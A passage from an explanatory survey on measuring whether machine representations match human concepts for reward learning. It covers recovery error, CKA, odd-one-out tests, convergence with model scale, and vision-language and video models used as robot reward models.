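Half the sum of the first two numbers gives closeness exactly. The best weights for tilt are (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). They fail away from the laptop because an upright cup and one on its side have the same embedding there. The best estimate for both is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the match is −0.5 − 0.03 = −0.53.

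An embedding with only two numbers, tilt plus closeness and tilt minus closeness, would score −0.02, although neither number is a feature the user has in mind. Dropping the third number from the network's embedding doubles the error to 1 and gives a score of −1.02. With λ above 0.5, the shortened embedding would score higher than the full one, so the designer's choice of λ can change the ranking. Bobu, Peng and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 when they recomputed earlier results with this formula.

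The recovery error also limits the error of a reward. If the true reward is w · φ_H, replacing φ_H with its estimate gives a reward that is linear in the embedding. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this reward is wrong in any situation by at most ‖w‖ times the length of the recovery error there. A small recovery error therefore guarantees that a good linear reward exists, but a learner may not find it from a limited number of comparisons. In the example, the user's weights are −2 for tilt and −0.9 for the rescaled closeness. The estimated reward is −1 for both situations away from the laptop, while the true rewards are 0 and −2.

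Squared errors depend on units, so the features need a common scale. The formula also sums errors over situations while the penalty stays fixed, so doubling the number of test situations halves the penalty's relative importance. Averaging the error over situations avoids this.

### Why the map stays linear

A flexible network could compute laptop closeness from raw coordinates, including the square root and cut-off. If the formula allowed such a network, raw input would get a perfect recovery error whenever the sensors recorded enough information, even though fitting the network could take a great many labels. Bobu, Peng and colleagues want to measure how *easily* the human features can be recovered, and they use linear maps as a reasonable stand-in for simple maps.

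A linear map cannot make up for a badly organized representation. As the hand crosses the laptop from left to right, its closeness to the laptop rises and then falls, but a weighted sum of the coordinates can only rise, fall or stay level throughout. The remaining error reflects what the reward learner would still have to learn. A linear map suits language reward models because their last step is linear. A reward with several layers on top of the embedding might use a concept that no linear map recovers, so a poor score is not conclusive for that design.

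Even a linear map is very flexible when the embedding is large. With an embedding of 2,048 random numbers, it can fit any labels on 1,000 situations perfectly, so the error is only meaningful on situations left out of the fitting. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) freeze each embedding, fit the linear map on 80% of the labelled robot movements and report the error on the other 20%.

### Comparing which things are similar

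Linear recovery needs a value for every feature in every test situation, and people can't give values for features they are unable to name. They can still judge that two situations are alike. Representational similarity analysis starts from two tables, one with people's similarity ratings for every pair of items and one with similarities computed from the machine's embeddings. The score is the correlation between the two tables:

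score = correlation of S_machine(i, j) with S_human(i, j) over all pairs i < j.

Wynn and colleagues used this kind of score for their 50 descriptions of actions, which make 1,225 pairs. A set of 1,854 items makes about 1.7 million pairs, too many for most projects to rate.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two similarity tables K and L, whose entries are products of embeddings (each number multiplied by its counterpart, then added up). One first centres both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, and then computes

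CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²).

The result is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. CKA involves no fitting, so it is sensitive to differences that linear recovery ignores. For example, an embedding of the four situations above might store tilt unchanged and closeness multiplied by ten. A linear map recovers both features with no error, but the embedding's CKA with the user's own features is only 0.71. An embedding that stores only closeness also has a CKA of 0.71.

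The stretched embedding works better for some learners than others. A linear reward trained on plenty of comparisons can give closeness a small weight and tilt a large one. But a learner that generalizes by similarity, like Wynn and colleagues' agents, would treat a spilled cup and an upright one as nearly the same.

Odd-one-out choices ask less of people than ratings. A person looks at three items and picks the one that fits least, so it doesn't matter whether one rater's "7 out of 10" is another's "5". Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, predict the choice from the similarity of the two items that remain:

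P(a is the odd one out) = e^(S(b, c)/T) / (e^(S(a, b)/T) + e^(S(a, c)/T) + e^(S(b, c)/T)).

T sets how random the choices are. With similarities of 2, 1 and 0 and T = 1, the model picks the most similar pair about 67% of the time. People are about as consistent. In THINGS, a public collection of 4.7 million such choices among 1,854 photographs of objects, two people who judge the same three pictures agree about two thirds of the time. The majority choice of the others correctly predicts each person's choice in 67.8% of cases. A model that reaches 60% is therefore close to the practical limit, while random guessing gives 33%.

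| Measure | What people supply | Changes to the embedding that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|
| Linear recovery error | A value for each feature in each situation | Rotating, stretching or mixing the numbers in any reversible linear way |
| Similarity analysis, using distances | A rating for each pair | Rotating, shifting, or scaling everything equally |
| CKA | Feature values, or a rating for each pair | Rotating, shifting, or scaling everything equally |
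| Odd-one-out accuracy, using products | Choices among three items | Rotating, or scaling everything equally |

All four need judgments about the same items that the machine represents. In *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) trained one network to imitate another's embeddings of handwritten digits without showing it which embedding belonged to which image. The new network reproduced the overall pattern of clusters but put the wrong digits in them, an error that eight matched examples corrected.

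### The few measurements made for reward learning

Bobu, Peng and colleagues found three comparisons relevant to how well robot representations match human ones. Embeddings trained with human task data matched up to 60% better than raw input. Features that people taught one at a time had a third of the error of raw input, but no advantage when they were noisy. In most cases, embeddings trained on similarity judgments matched better than both raw input and embeddings trained without human labels.

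These figures are weaker evidence about human concepts than they appear. The 60% comes from *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2022), in which the representation to be matched belonged to a trained machine partner. Several hundred online workers later worked with the machines and predicted when the machines would succeed, but this tested teamwork rather than whether concepts matched.

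The result for taught features comes from the experiments by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues described earlier, which compared the errors of finished rewards, not of individual human features. Bobu, Peng and colleagues recalculated the comparison with their own score, using the researchers' formulas in place of φ_H.

The third comparison is the most informative, because Bobu, Liu and colleagues measured both the features and the rewards. They showed people three movements of a robot arm and asked which two were most alike. Training then pulled the embeddings of those two together and pushed the third away. In simulation, each arm movement was represented by 2,037 raw numbers, and the simulated user's four features were height above the table, tilt, distance from the laptop and distance from a person. After 1,000 similarity judgments, the embeddings recovered these features better than any alternative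 tested, and rewards trained on them predicted new preferences better. After 100 judgments, the method predicted preferences about the arm's movements no better than chance.

Ten people then gave 100 similarity judgments each, for a task with two features. The resulting embedding recovered the features about twice as well as a network with random weights. It also led to more accurate rewards, including for users whose judgments were left out of training (p = 0.04), although the gain was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to say which movements were alike when both features changed at once.

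In the simulations, the untrained network used as a baseline often did better than embeddings pretrained on preference comparisons, probably because those embeddings had picked up spurious features. A designer who compares an embedding only with raw input could miss that it does worse than an untrained network.

Even in the third comparison, the "human" features were the researchers' formulas. Wynn and colleagues did collect similarity ratings for actions from people, but nobody in these robot studies asked users for their own feature values and compared an embedding with them.

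### A good fit can favour the wrong model

Many studies fit a map before they compare similarities. They multiply the table of embeddings X by a table of weights W and compute similarities from the result:

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ.

For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, a full matrix W has about 4.2 million entries. Fitting it usually makes predictions of people's choices much more accurate, but Avitan and Golan show that the model that best predicts these choices may not be the one that represents things as people do.

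Researchers fitted each of twenty image networks to 4.5 million of the human choices in THINGS. They then used one fitted network at a time to generate artificial choices, with as much randomness as the human ones. They tested all twenty networks as explanations of these choices, fitting W from scratch for each. The correct answer was the network that had generated the choices, which a random guess would identify 5% of the time.

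With a few thousand choices, the comparison identified the network that had generated them less than 20% of the time. Accuracy was still below 50% with 100,000 choices, and it levelled off below 80% with 4.2 million. Reducing every network to 500 numbers, so that all had an equally large W, did not help. The mistakes were also systematic, as the comparison often picked one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, for data that another had generated. A more restricted W made the right network easier to identify, but it predicted real people's choices less well.

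This test always included the correct answer among the candidates, which a comparison with real people cannot do because no candidate is a human mind. The experiment covers only pictures of objects and one kind of judgment, but it gives strong reason to doubt model rankings based on small differences in accuracy after flexible fitting.

The problem matters less to someone who only wants to build a reward. They will fit a linear layer anyway, so they need to know whether it can recover the relevant concepts in new situations. The robot's user is unaffected by whether another network would have represented those concepts in a more human way. But a high score after fitting does not justify trusting the embedding with untested concepts, and an unfitted measure such as CKA is a useful additional check for those.

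### Similarity depends on context

Using a single table of similarities assumes that two things are equally alike in every context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When a picture of a deer is the context, people pick the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals.

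One model computes the similarity of items i and j in context c as x_iᵀ A_c x_j. A small network produces the table A_c from the context picture, so the model can give "contains an animal" more weight when that picture shows a deer than in other contexts. Using context raised odd-one-out accuracy for all three types of image network tested, by up to 15% over a model without context.

Part of this gain came from how the data were constructed. Participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned these answers into odd-one-out choices by grouping the two chosen pictures with one that the participant had not chosen. Only a model given the central picture had the information on which people based their answers. The size of the gain therefore doesn't show how strongly context affects ordinary similarity judgments, though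 the deer example is convincing on its own.

How similar two robot paths are depends partly on the task. Two paths that differ only in how far the robot tilts a cup are much alike if the cup is empty but very different if it is full of coffee. If people label similarity without being told about the coffee, their labels may give a misleading score for the representation of a robot that carries it.

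### What an average can hide

If a linear map recovers nine of ten concepts perfectly and the tenth not at all, it explains 90% of the variation on average across the concepts. But if the tenth concept is closeness to the laptop, and the user cares about little else, a reward built on this embedding is nearly useless. The designer should report a separate error for each concept and check those with large weights most carefully. Teaching risk combines weights and missing features in a similar way.

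Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, object to CKA and related scores on the same ground, that a single number doesn't identify which features two systems share. They use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an embedding as a long list of candidate concepts, only a few of them active at once. They score a match between two networks by building a probe from a few concepts in one, transferring its weights to the corresponding concepts in the other, and checking whether the probe still works.

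One network's embeddings could be translated well into another's overall without the two networks' concepts matching. Autoencoders trained to translate between the embeddings of two image networks scored 0.73 on translation but only 0.22 on matching concepts. Training them to match concepts instead gave scores of 0.14 and 0.60, respectively.

The researchers also checked the concept scores against human judgment. Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives, made 2,063 choices. For each choice, a volunteer saw the images that most strongly activated a concept in one network, then picked which of two image sets from another network looked more similar to them. One set belonged to the supposedly matching concept and the other to a random one.

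| Concepts | Volunteers picked the matching set |
|---|---|
| From networks with no training to align them | 51.7% |
| From aligned networks, low score | 58.6% |
| From aligned networks, high score | 66.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Ranking the matches by score gives the same order as people's judgments, and the difference between low and high scores is larger than chance would explain. But the volunteers rejected a third of the matches that scored well, and eight acquaintances of the researchers are a narrow sample. Results also varied far more between concepts than between people, so the average is a poor guide to any particular concept. The check covers only matches between two networks, which could share a concept that no person uses.

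A concept can also be present in an embedding without affecting the reward. In the three-number example, closeness can be recovered with zero error, whatever the reward is. Suppose the reward is the second number minus the first. It is −2 for a cup on its side over the laptop and 0 in the other three situations, so the robot is not penalized for carrying an upright cup over the keyboard. To detect this, one has to change closeness alone and look at the reward, as Reber and colleagues do with rewritten texts.

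An embedding that recovers the true features better may not produce a more accurate reward. In a simple grid simulation by Bobu, Liu and colleagues, an embedding trained on ten simulated users' preferences recovered the true features better than one trained on a single user's, but rewards learned from the two embeddings were about equally accurate.

### A protocol for designers

The following steps combine the useful parts of these methods. They are for a designer who has a few candidate representations and access to some of the future users.

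1. **Choose the concepts.** List everything the reward might plausibly depend on, and a few things it should ignore, such as the colour of the desk. The list also needs the right level of generality. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* distinguishes features that are missing, irrelevant or too specific, such as "laptop" where the user means any electronic device. In its simulated navigation tasks, a method that could only add features earned a perfect score of 1.00 when one was missing and 0.95 when one was irrelevant, but 0.59 when one was too specific.

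2. **Collect labels from people.** Describe the task first, then ask for a value for each concept in each situation. Several people should label the same situations, since their disagreement limits how well any representation can score. Where users struggle to put a concern into words, odd-one-out choices can reveal that the list is incomplete.

3. **Test on shifted situations.** Fit the linear map on ordinary desks and measure its error on unusual ones, concept by concept. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues moved the laptop to a place where it had not been during training. They also divided each error by that of an untrained network, so that 1 means no better than random. The test set should also include situations that only an optimized policy would reach.

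4. **Check that the reward uses the concepts.** Train a reward on each representation, from the same comparisons. Then vary one concept at a time and see whether the reward changes in the right direction, and whether it stays put when the colour of the desk changes.

5. **Confirm that the score predicts reward quality.** Let the robot plan with each learned reward and evaluate the resulting behaviour as

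   normalized reward = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst),

   where R is the true reward of the behaviour. For the three paths in the earlier example, going around the laptop scores 1, going over it scores 0, and the wide detour scores (−2.0 + 3.5) / (−1.2 + 3.5) ≈ 0.65. Bobu, Liu and colleagues averaged their results over 20 different simulated preferences, which guards against a representation that happens to suit one user. Real users have to compare the behaviours directly.

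If the representation that best matches human concepts doesn't produce the best behaviour, the designer should choose the one that does. They should also revisit the list of concepts, because an important one is probably missing or has too little weight in the score.

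## Whether larger models come to share human concepts

Testing a representation concept by concept takes time, and some researchers expect larger models to make it unnecessary. The best-known argument for this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision began by programming in what they knew about the subject, but general methods that used more computation eventually did better. A formula for a cup's closeness to a laptop is also programmed-in knowledge, so Sutton's lesson suggests that a large enough model will find better features than a designer can write.

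The lesson applies only partly to rewards. A chess program can use more computation to win more often because the rules define winning. In reward learning, the machine has no such definition. A larger model is better at predicting text or images, but this helps with rewards only if learning to predict well also teaches the model the concepts people use to judge.

### Why prediction might lead to human concepts

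The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that larger models will come to share human concepts, and calls his claim the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict nearly all of its effects from its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth holds that most of the world can be summarised this way, that human concepts such as "tree" are mostly such summaries, and that very different learners will find the same ones. In *Alignment by Default* (2020), he extended the idea to values. If human values are themselves a natural summary of how people behave, a model trained only to predict may already contain them, and a little further training on human labels could be enough to make it act on them. He thought this outcome possible but unlikely, partly because a model of how people produce the labels may fit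 them better than a model of what people value.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a similar claim about neural networks. They propose that networks with different designs, data and training tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality, and they suggest three causes:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general training narrows the choice.
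- A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, whatever its design.
- Deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly.

They also prove convergence for an idealized world. It consists of separate events, and each sensor records every event in its own way without losing any information. A network learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. Its best embedding f then satisfies

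f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant.

Suppose cups appear in 1% of all moments, laptops in 1%, and both together in 0.1%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.01%. The actual rate is ten times that, and the natural logarithm of this ratio is about 2.3. When every cup produces exactly one kind of image and one word, photographs and text contain the same frequencies. A vision model and a language model will therefore learn the same table of similarities.

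Real sensors lose information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words can't fully convey a solar eclipse and that a picture can't convey a belief in free speech. They expect two models to converge only as far as their inputs share information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also objects that the proposed endpoint is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. A larger problem for reward learning is that the table records only how often things occur together, so it includes how much people mind a spilled cup only where their behaviour or writing reveals it.

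### Containing, encoding and using a concept

Even if larger models do acquire human concepts, a designer who relies on this needs three separate things to be true:

- **Containing:** the model's embedding differs between situations that people distinguish.
- **Simple encoding:** a linear map, or something nearly as simple, can read the concept from the embedding.
- **Use:** a reward trained on the embedding depends on the concept and not on something that merely goes along with it.

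A representation can contain the information needed to compute a concept without encoding the concept simply, as raw coordinates do for closeness to the laptop. Even if an embedding encodes a concept perfectly, the reward computed from it may not depend on that concept.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when a pretrained model's features are enough. They separate what happened from what the evaluator believes happened. Suppose the robot carries a cup directly over the laptop, where closeness is 0.3, but in the user's video the cup seems to pass twenty centimetres to the side, where closeness is 0.1. If the user's weight on closeness is −3, they score this moment −0.3. A learner that matches the score to the real closeness infers a weight of −1, while one that matches it to the believed closeness recovers −3.

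In general, let φ_H(x) be the person's features of a behaviour x, and b_H(o) the feature values that the person believes in after watching the recording o. The feedback is w · b_H(o), while the true reward is w · φ_H(x). Let φ_M(x) be a pretrained model's embedding of the behaviour, and b_M(o) its embedding of the recording as the person understands it. The model's features are sufficient if a single table of weights F translates both into the person's terms:

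Fᵀφ_M(x) = φ_H(x) and Fᵀb_M(o) = b_H(o).

The weights v = Fw then give v · φ_M(x) = w · φ_H(x) for every behaviour and v · b_M(o) = w · b_H(o) for every recording. A linear reward on the embedding can therefore reproduce both what the person wants and the person's mistaken feedback.

Training finds weights that fit the feedback, but they may not be Fw. The reward is still correct if the embedding of every behaviour is a weighted sum of the embeddings b_M of rated recordings. For example, if φ_M(x) = 2b_M(o₁) − b_M(o₂), then all weights that fit the feedback give x the same reward, which is twice the score of o₁ minus the score of o₂. The reward can therefore be correct even if an evaluator of computer code overlooks a security hole in one program, provided they notice one in another and b_M reflects which holes they noticed.

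Larger models help with the translation because a bigger embedding is more likely to contain everything the person judges by. But they make this last condition harder to meet. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback leaves at least as much of the reward undetermined with the model's features as with the person's own, so the designer may need more ratings, as with any longer list of features.

The work is theoretical and assumes that an exact translation F exists. To support this assumption, Lang and Forré cite research that uses linear maps to read human concepts from language models. Obtaining b_M is harder, since this embedding has to reproduce the person's mistakes. They suggest prompting the model to judge like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They consider this the most speculative part of their proposal.

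### How far models agree with one another

Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis by measuring what share of an item's nearest neighbours two models had in common. An item's nearest neighbours are the items that a model represents as most similar to it. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks agreed more with each other. The researchers then gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

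The highest score in this second test was only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. At that score, two models share on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours for each item. Chance alone would give about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so the models share far more neighbours than unrelated models would. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

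Other measures had suggested stronger convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of these scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. One cause is wide embeddings. Two unrelated embeddings of 1,000 random numbers have a CKA of about 0.5 on 1,000 items, when it should be 0. Another cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score.

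To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole comparison many times. They take the score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time as the new zero:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative.

If the raw score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2. The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly a language model's agreement with vision models correlated with its ability.

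| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, which uses all similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which uses all positions after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the measures behind this conclusion differ in two ways. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, which connects all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counts the links that two models share. This agreement also rose with model capacity after the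 correction, so convergence is not confined to nearest neighbours.

You and colleagues then required the models to agree on distances as well. They multiplied each shared link by

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling. As τ became smaller, agreement fell and the trend with model capacity flattened. Some of this was bound to happen. With τ = 1, a distance twice as long in one model halves the link's contribution. At the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, a difference of just 1% reduces it to practically nothing. The experiment rules out nearly identical distances but is weaker evidence against rough agreement.

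The number of items matters more for anyone building a reward. Among a thousand varied pictures, the nearest neighbour of a coffee cup may be the only other piece of crockery, but among a million, a model has to pick out the most similar cup. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that as the collection grows, agreement on the single nearest neighbour falls by a factor of 50 between vision and language models, but by at most a factor of 2 between models of the same kind. The paper interprets earlier results as mostly reflecting shared broad categories. A robot's user needs finer distinctions, such as between an upright cup and the same cup tilted.

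*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent convergence may come from spurious correlations. The agreement on neighbours survives the shuffling test, which removes agreement due to chance, but the test can't remove a mistake that two models share because their training data contain the same accidental pattern. The evidence is also weaker outside images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports convergence among networks that predict how an environment will change, but with limits that depend on the networks' architecture. Huh and colleagues saw less convergence in robotics than in vision and language, and they attribute this to the cost of hardware, which restricts the amount and variety of data.

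### Whether larger models judge similarity as people do

Two models can agree with each other and both differ from people, so whether they match people has to be tested separately. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared more than 75 image networks with human similarity judgments. Training data and objectives strongly affected how well the networks matched those judgments, while size and architecture had very little effect. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained existing vision models using human judgments. The models then matched people better, so the large pretrained models had evidently not fully matched people before.

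Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found that much simpler training can do better. They trained hundreds of networks on the same photographs and changed only the labels. To make eight classes, they took the embeddings of a pretrained network, found the three directions in which the photographs varied most, and split the collection in half along each. Each of these labels carries three bits of information, compared with about ten for a label from the usual 1,000 categories.

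Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched activity in higher visual areas of human and macaque brains at least as well as networks trained on 1,000. The coarsely trained networks also matched human odd-one-out choices in THINGS better than every other model tested, including CLIP and Meta's DINOv3, which were trained on far more data. Networks trained on photographs grouped by raw pixel statistics learned representations that only weakly resembled brain activity, so the labels have to draw meaningful distinctions.

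This is a clear counterexample to the idea that human-like similarity requires scale, though the labels in the main experiments drew on knowledge from pretrained networks. Mehta and Bonner saw similar results with labels they had written by hand. This doesn't mean a designer should build rewards on a network trained with eight classes. Most sets of three objects in THINGS mix very different things, such as an animal, a tool and a vehicle, and broad categories are enough to answer many of these questions. A reward may depend on differences within a category, which training on eight labels doesn't require a network to preserve.

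Larger language models tend to have more human-like representations, but size may not be the cause. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third. From each model's answers, the researchers calculated 30-number embeddings of 128 objects, then measured how much of the variation in a human embedding these could explain after rotation and rescaling.

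The number of parameters correlated with this score at 0.45, but size had no reliable effect of its own in a regression that included all recorded model properties. Training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor, and wider internal layers also helped. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released after most of these models, matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on reasoning tests. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did surprisingly well for its size.

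Two features of the design make these results hard to interpret. Models with wider layers also have more parameters, so a regression that holds width constant removes part of what people mean by scale. The embeddings also came from answers to written questions, so a model that follows instructions badly will look unlike people even if its internal representation is good. Instruction-trained models may therefore have done better partly because they are better at answering questions.

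Brain recordings avoid the second problem because researchers can compare them with a model's internal numbers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies, mostly of people listening, reading or watching films. Larger models usually predicted brain activity better. In one study, each doubling in size improved the predictions by about the same amount. But a longer list of numbers can fit brain activity better whatever it contains, and when another study controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the benefit of size shrank or even reversed. A third study found that 100 million words of training, roughly what a child might hear, already gave nearly the best match.

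The amount and kind of data may matter more than the size of the model. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Invariance Drives Convergence in AI and Brain Representations*, compared 60 vision models with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. The embeddings that best predicted brain activity had a similar structure among close neighbours and distant ones. This property was stronger in models trained on larger datasets and in those trained with language as well as images. The study compared existing models that differ in many ways, so it can't establish which difference was responsible.

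### Which concepts converge

An overall similarity score can rise while some concepts stay as far from people's as before. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) examined ten dimensions of meaning separately. Twenty people and five language models rated 766 Chinese nouns and verbs on each dimension, such as how strongly a word relates to space or social life. The researchers ranked the models by estimated size: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

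They also recorded the brain activity of one person telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to them. From the word ratings, they estimated the part of the speaker's activity related to each dimension and used it to predict the listeners' activity. They then calculated how much of the predictive power of the human and model ratings together came from the human ratings alone. A value near 1 means that the model's ratings added almost no predictive power.

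| Dimension | Do ratings get closer to people's in larger models? | Does the overlap in predicting brain activity grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, movement, space, time, social life, attention, motivation | Yes | Yes |
| Animacy (whether something is alive) | No clear trend (p = 0.21) | Yes |
| Causality | Yes | No clear trend (p = 0.49) |
| Emotion | No clear trend (p = 0.08) | No clear trend (p = 0.68) |

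Emotion is the only dimension without a clear trend on either measure, and it had the lowest overlap. The evidence on animacy and causality depends on the method. Ratings for social life improved with model size, but Hong and colleagues still count it among the dimensions where models differ most from people. Ratings that don't improve may already have been good in the smallest model.

The study covers only five models, all now several generations old, so it can't show what happens at larger scales. The models also differ in ways other than size, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of size. The study's result for emotion seems to conflict with a further test by Studdiford and colleagues, who repeated their questions with 213 words for emotions. In that test, models with wider layers matched people better, and the correlation with embedding width was 0.56. But placing "anger" closer to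 "rage" than to "joy" requires knowing how emotion words relate, while rating how emotional the word "father" is requires judging what the word means to people, which text may provide less information about.

Results were similarly uneven across the objects in Studdiford and colleagues' main test. Models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, and better on concrete words than on words with several meanings. Models also seem to do poorly on moral concepts, since the language models in Wynn and colleagues' experiment agreed only weakly with people about which actions are alike.

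Increasing a model's size therefore helps most with broad categories of concrete things and with dimensions such as space, time and perception. A designer can reasonably expect a large pretrained model to distinguish a laptop from a notebook, but should test it before relying on it to judge whether a remark would hurt someone or to detect fine physical differences such as the tilt of a cup.

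## Using a pretrained model as the basis of a reward

A designer who builds a reward on a pretrained model cares more about the behaviour the reward produces than about how humanlike the model's embedding is. Researchers have tested such rewards for robots, where the model processes images or video, and for language systems.

### Comparing a picture with a sentence

A vision-language model processes both images and text. OpenAI's CLIP has one network that turns an image into an embedding and another that turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length, and training on captioned pictures makes the two similar when picture and caption match. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity directly as a reward for a simulated humanoid robot. The user writes a sentence such as "a humanoid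 robot kneeling", and the reward is

r(s) = (t · i(s)) / (‖t‖ ‖i(s)‖),

where t is the sentence's embedding and i(s) is the embedding of a picture of state s. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way. Nobody has to label anything.

The robot learned five of eight tasks with a 100% success rate, including kneeling, doing the splits and sitting in a lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. Standing with crossed arms looks much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish such similar poses. One of the researchers judged all the attempts.

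The robot never learned to kneel with three smaller versions of CLIP, but always succeeded with the largest. Yet the agreement between the reward and human labels of single pictures improved smoothly with model size, so that score alone would not have predicted the size at which the robot began to succeed. Success also depended on the simulator's appearance, rising from 36% with the original colours and camera to 91% with more realistic textures, and to 100% with a better camera position as well.

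Plain similarity also depends on irrelevant parts of the picture. Rocamonde and colleagues reduce their influence with a second, neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot". Let b and g be the embeddings of the neutral sentence and the goal, scaled to length 1. Moving a picture's embedding to the nearest point on the line through b and g keeps only its position along the direction from one description to the other. Suppose b = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the third number depends only on the background. A standing robot in front of the usual background has the embedding (1, 0, 0), and a kneeling robot in front of an odd background has (0.64, 0.48, 0.6). Both have a similarity of 0.8 to the goal. After the move, the kneeling robot is at (0.82, 0.54, 0), very close to g, and the standing robot is still at b. In the experiments, moving embeddings part of the way usually worked better than moving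 them fully or not at all, since moving them onto the line can also remove relevant information.

### Scoring progress from video

Later systems process whole videos and are further trained on robot data. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL to score an attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

Public robot data consists mostly of successful demonstrations, so the researchers had to create failures, which they did partly by pairing videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and as no success for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short. Training the smaller model without these artificial failures raised its average error from 0.845 points to 1.450.

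Lee and colleagues then compared 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose scores people had checked. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B without the extra training | 0.892 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robots | 0.906 |

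If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 points, so even the best model's error is considerable. The general models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5, and training on 45,000 robot examples helped more than the much greater general ability of the largest models.

Errors differ widely between robots and scenes, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another, and Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 to 1.49. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.39 on a two-armed robot, so a designer working with one robot can't rely on the overall ranking.

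Lee and colleagues used the reward models' scores for reinforcement learning on a real robot arm, in two tasks that the models had not been trained on. With rewards from RoboReward 8B, the success rate rose from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer. The rates reached 75% and 90% with rewards from a person, but only 10% and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

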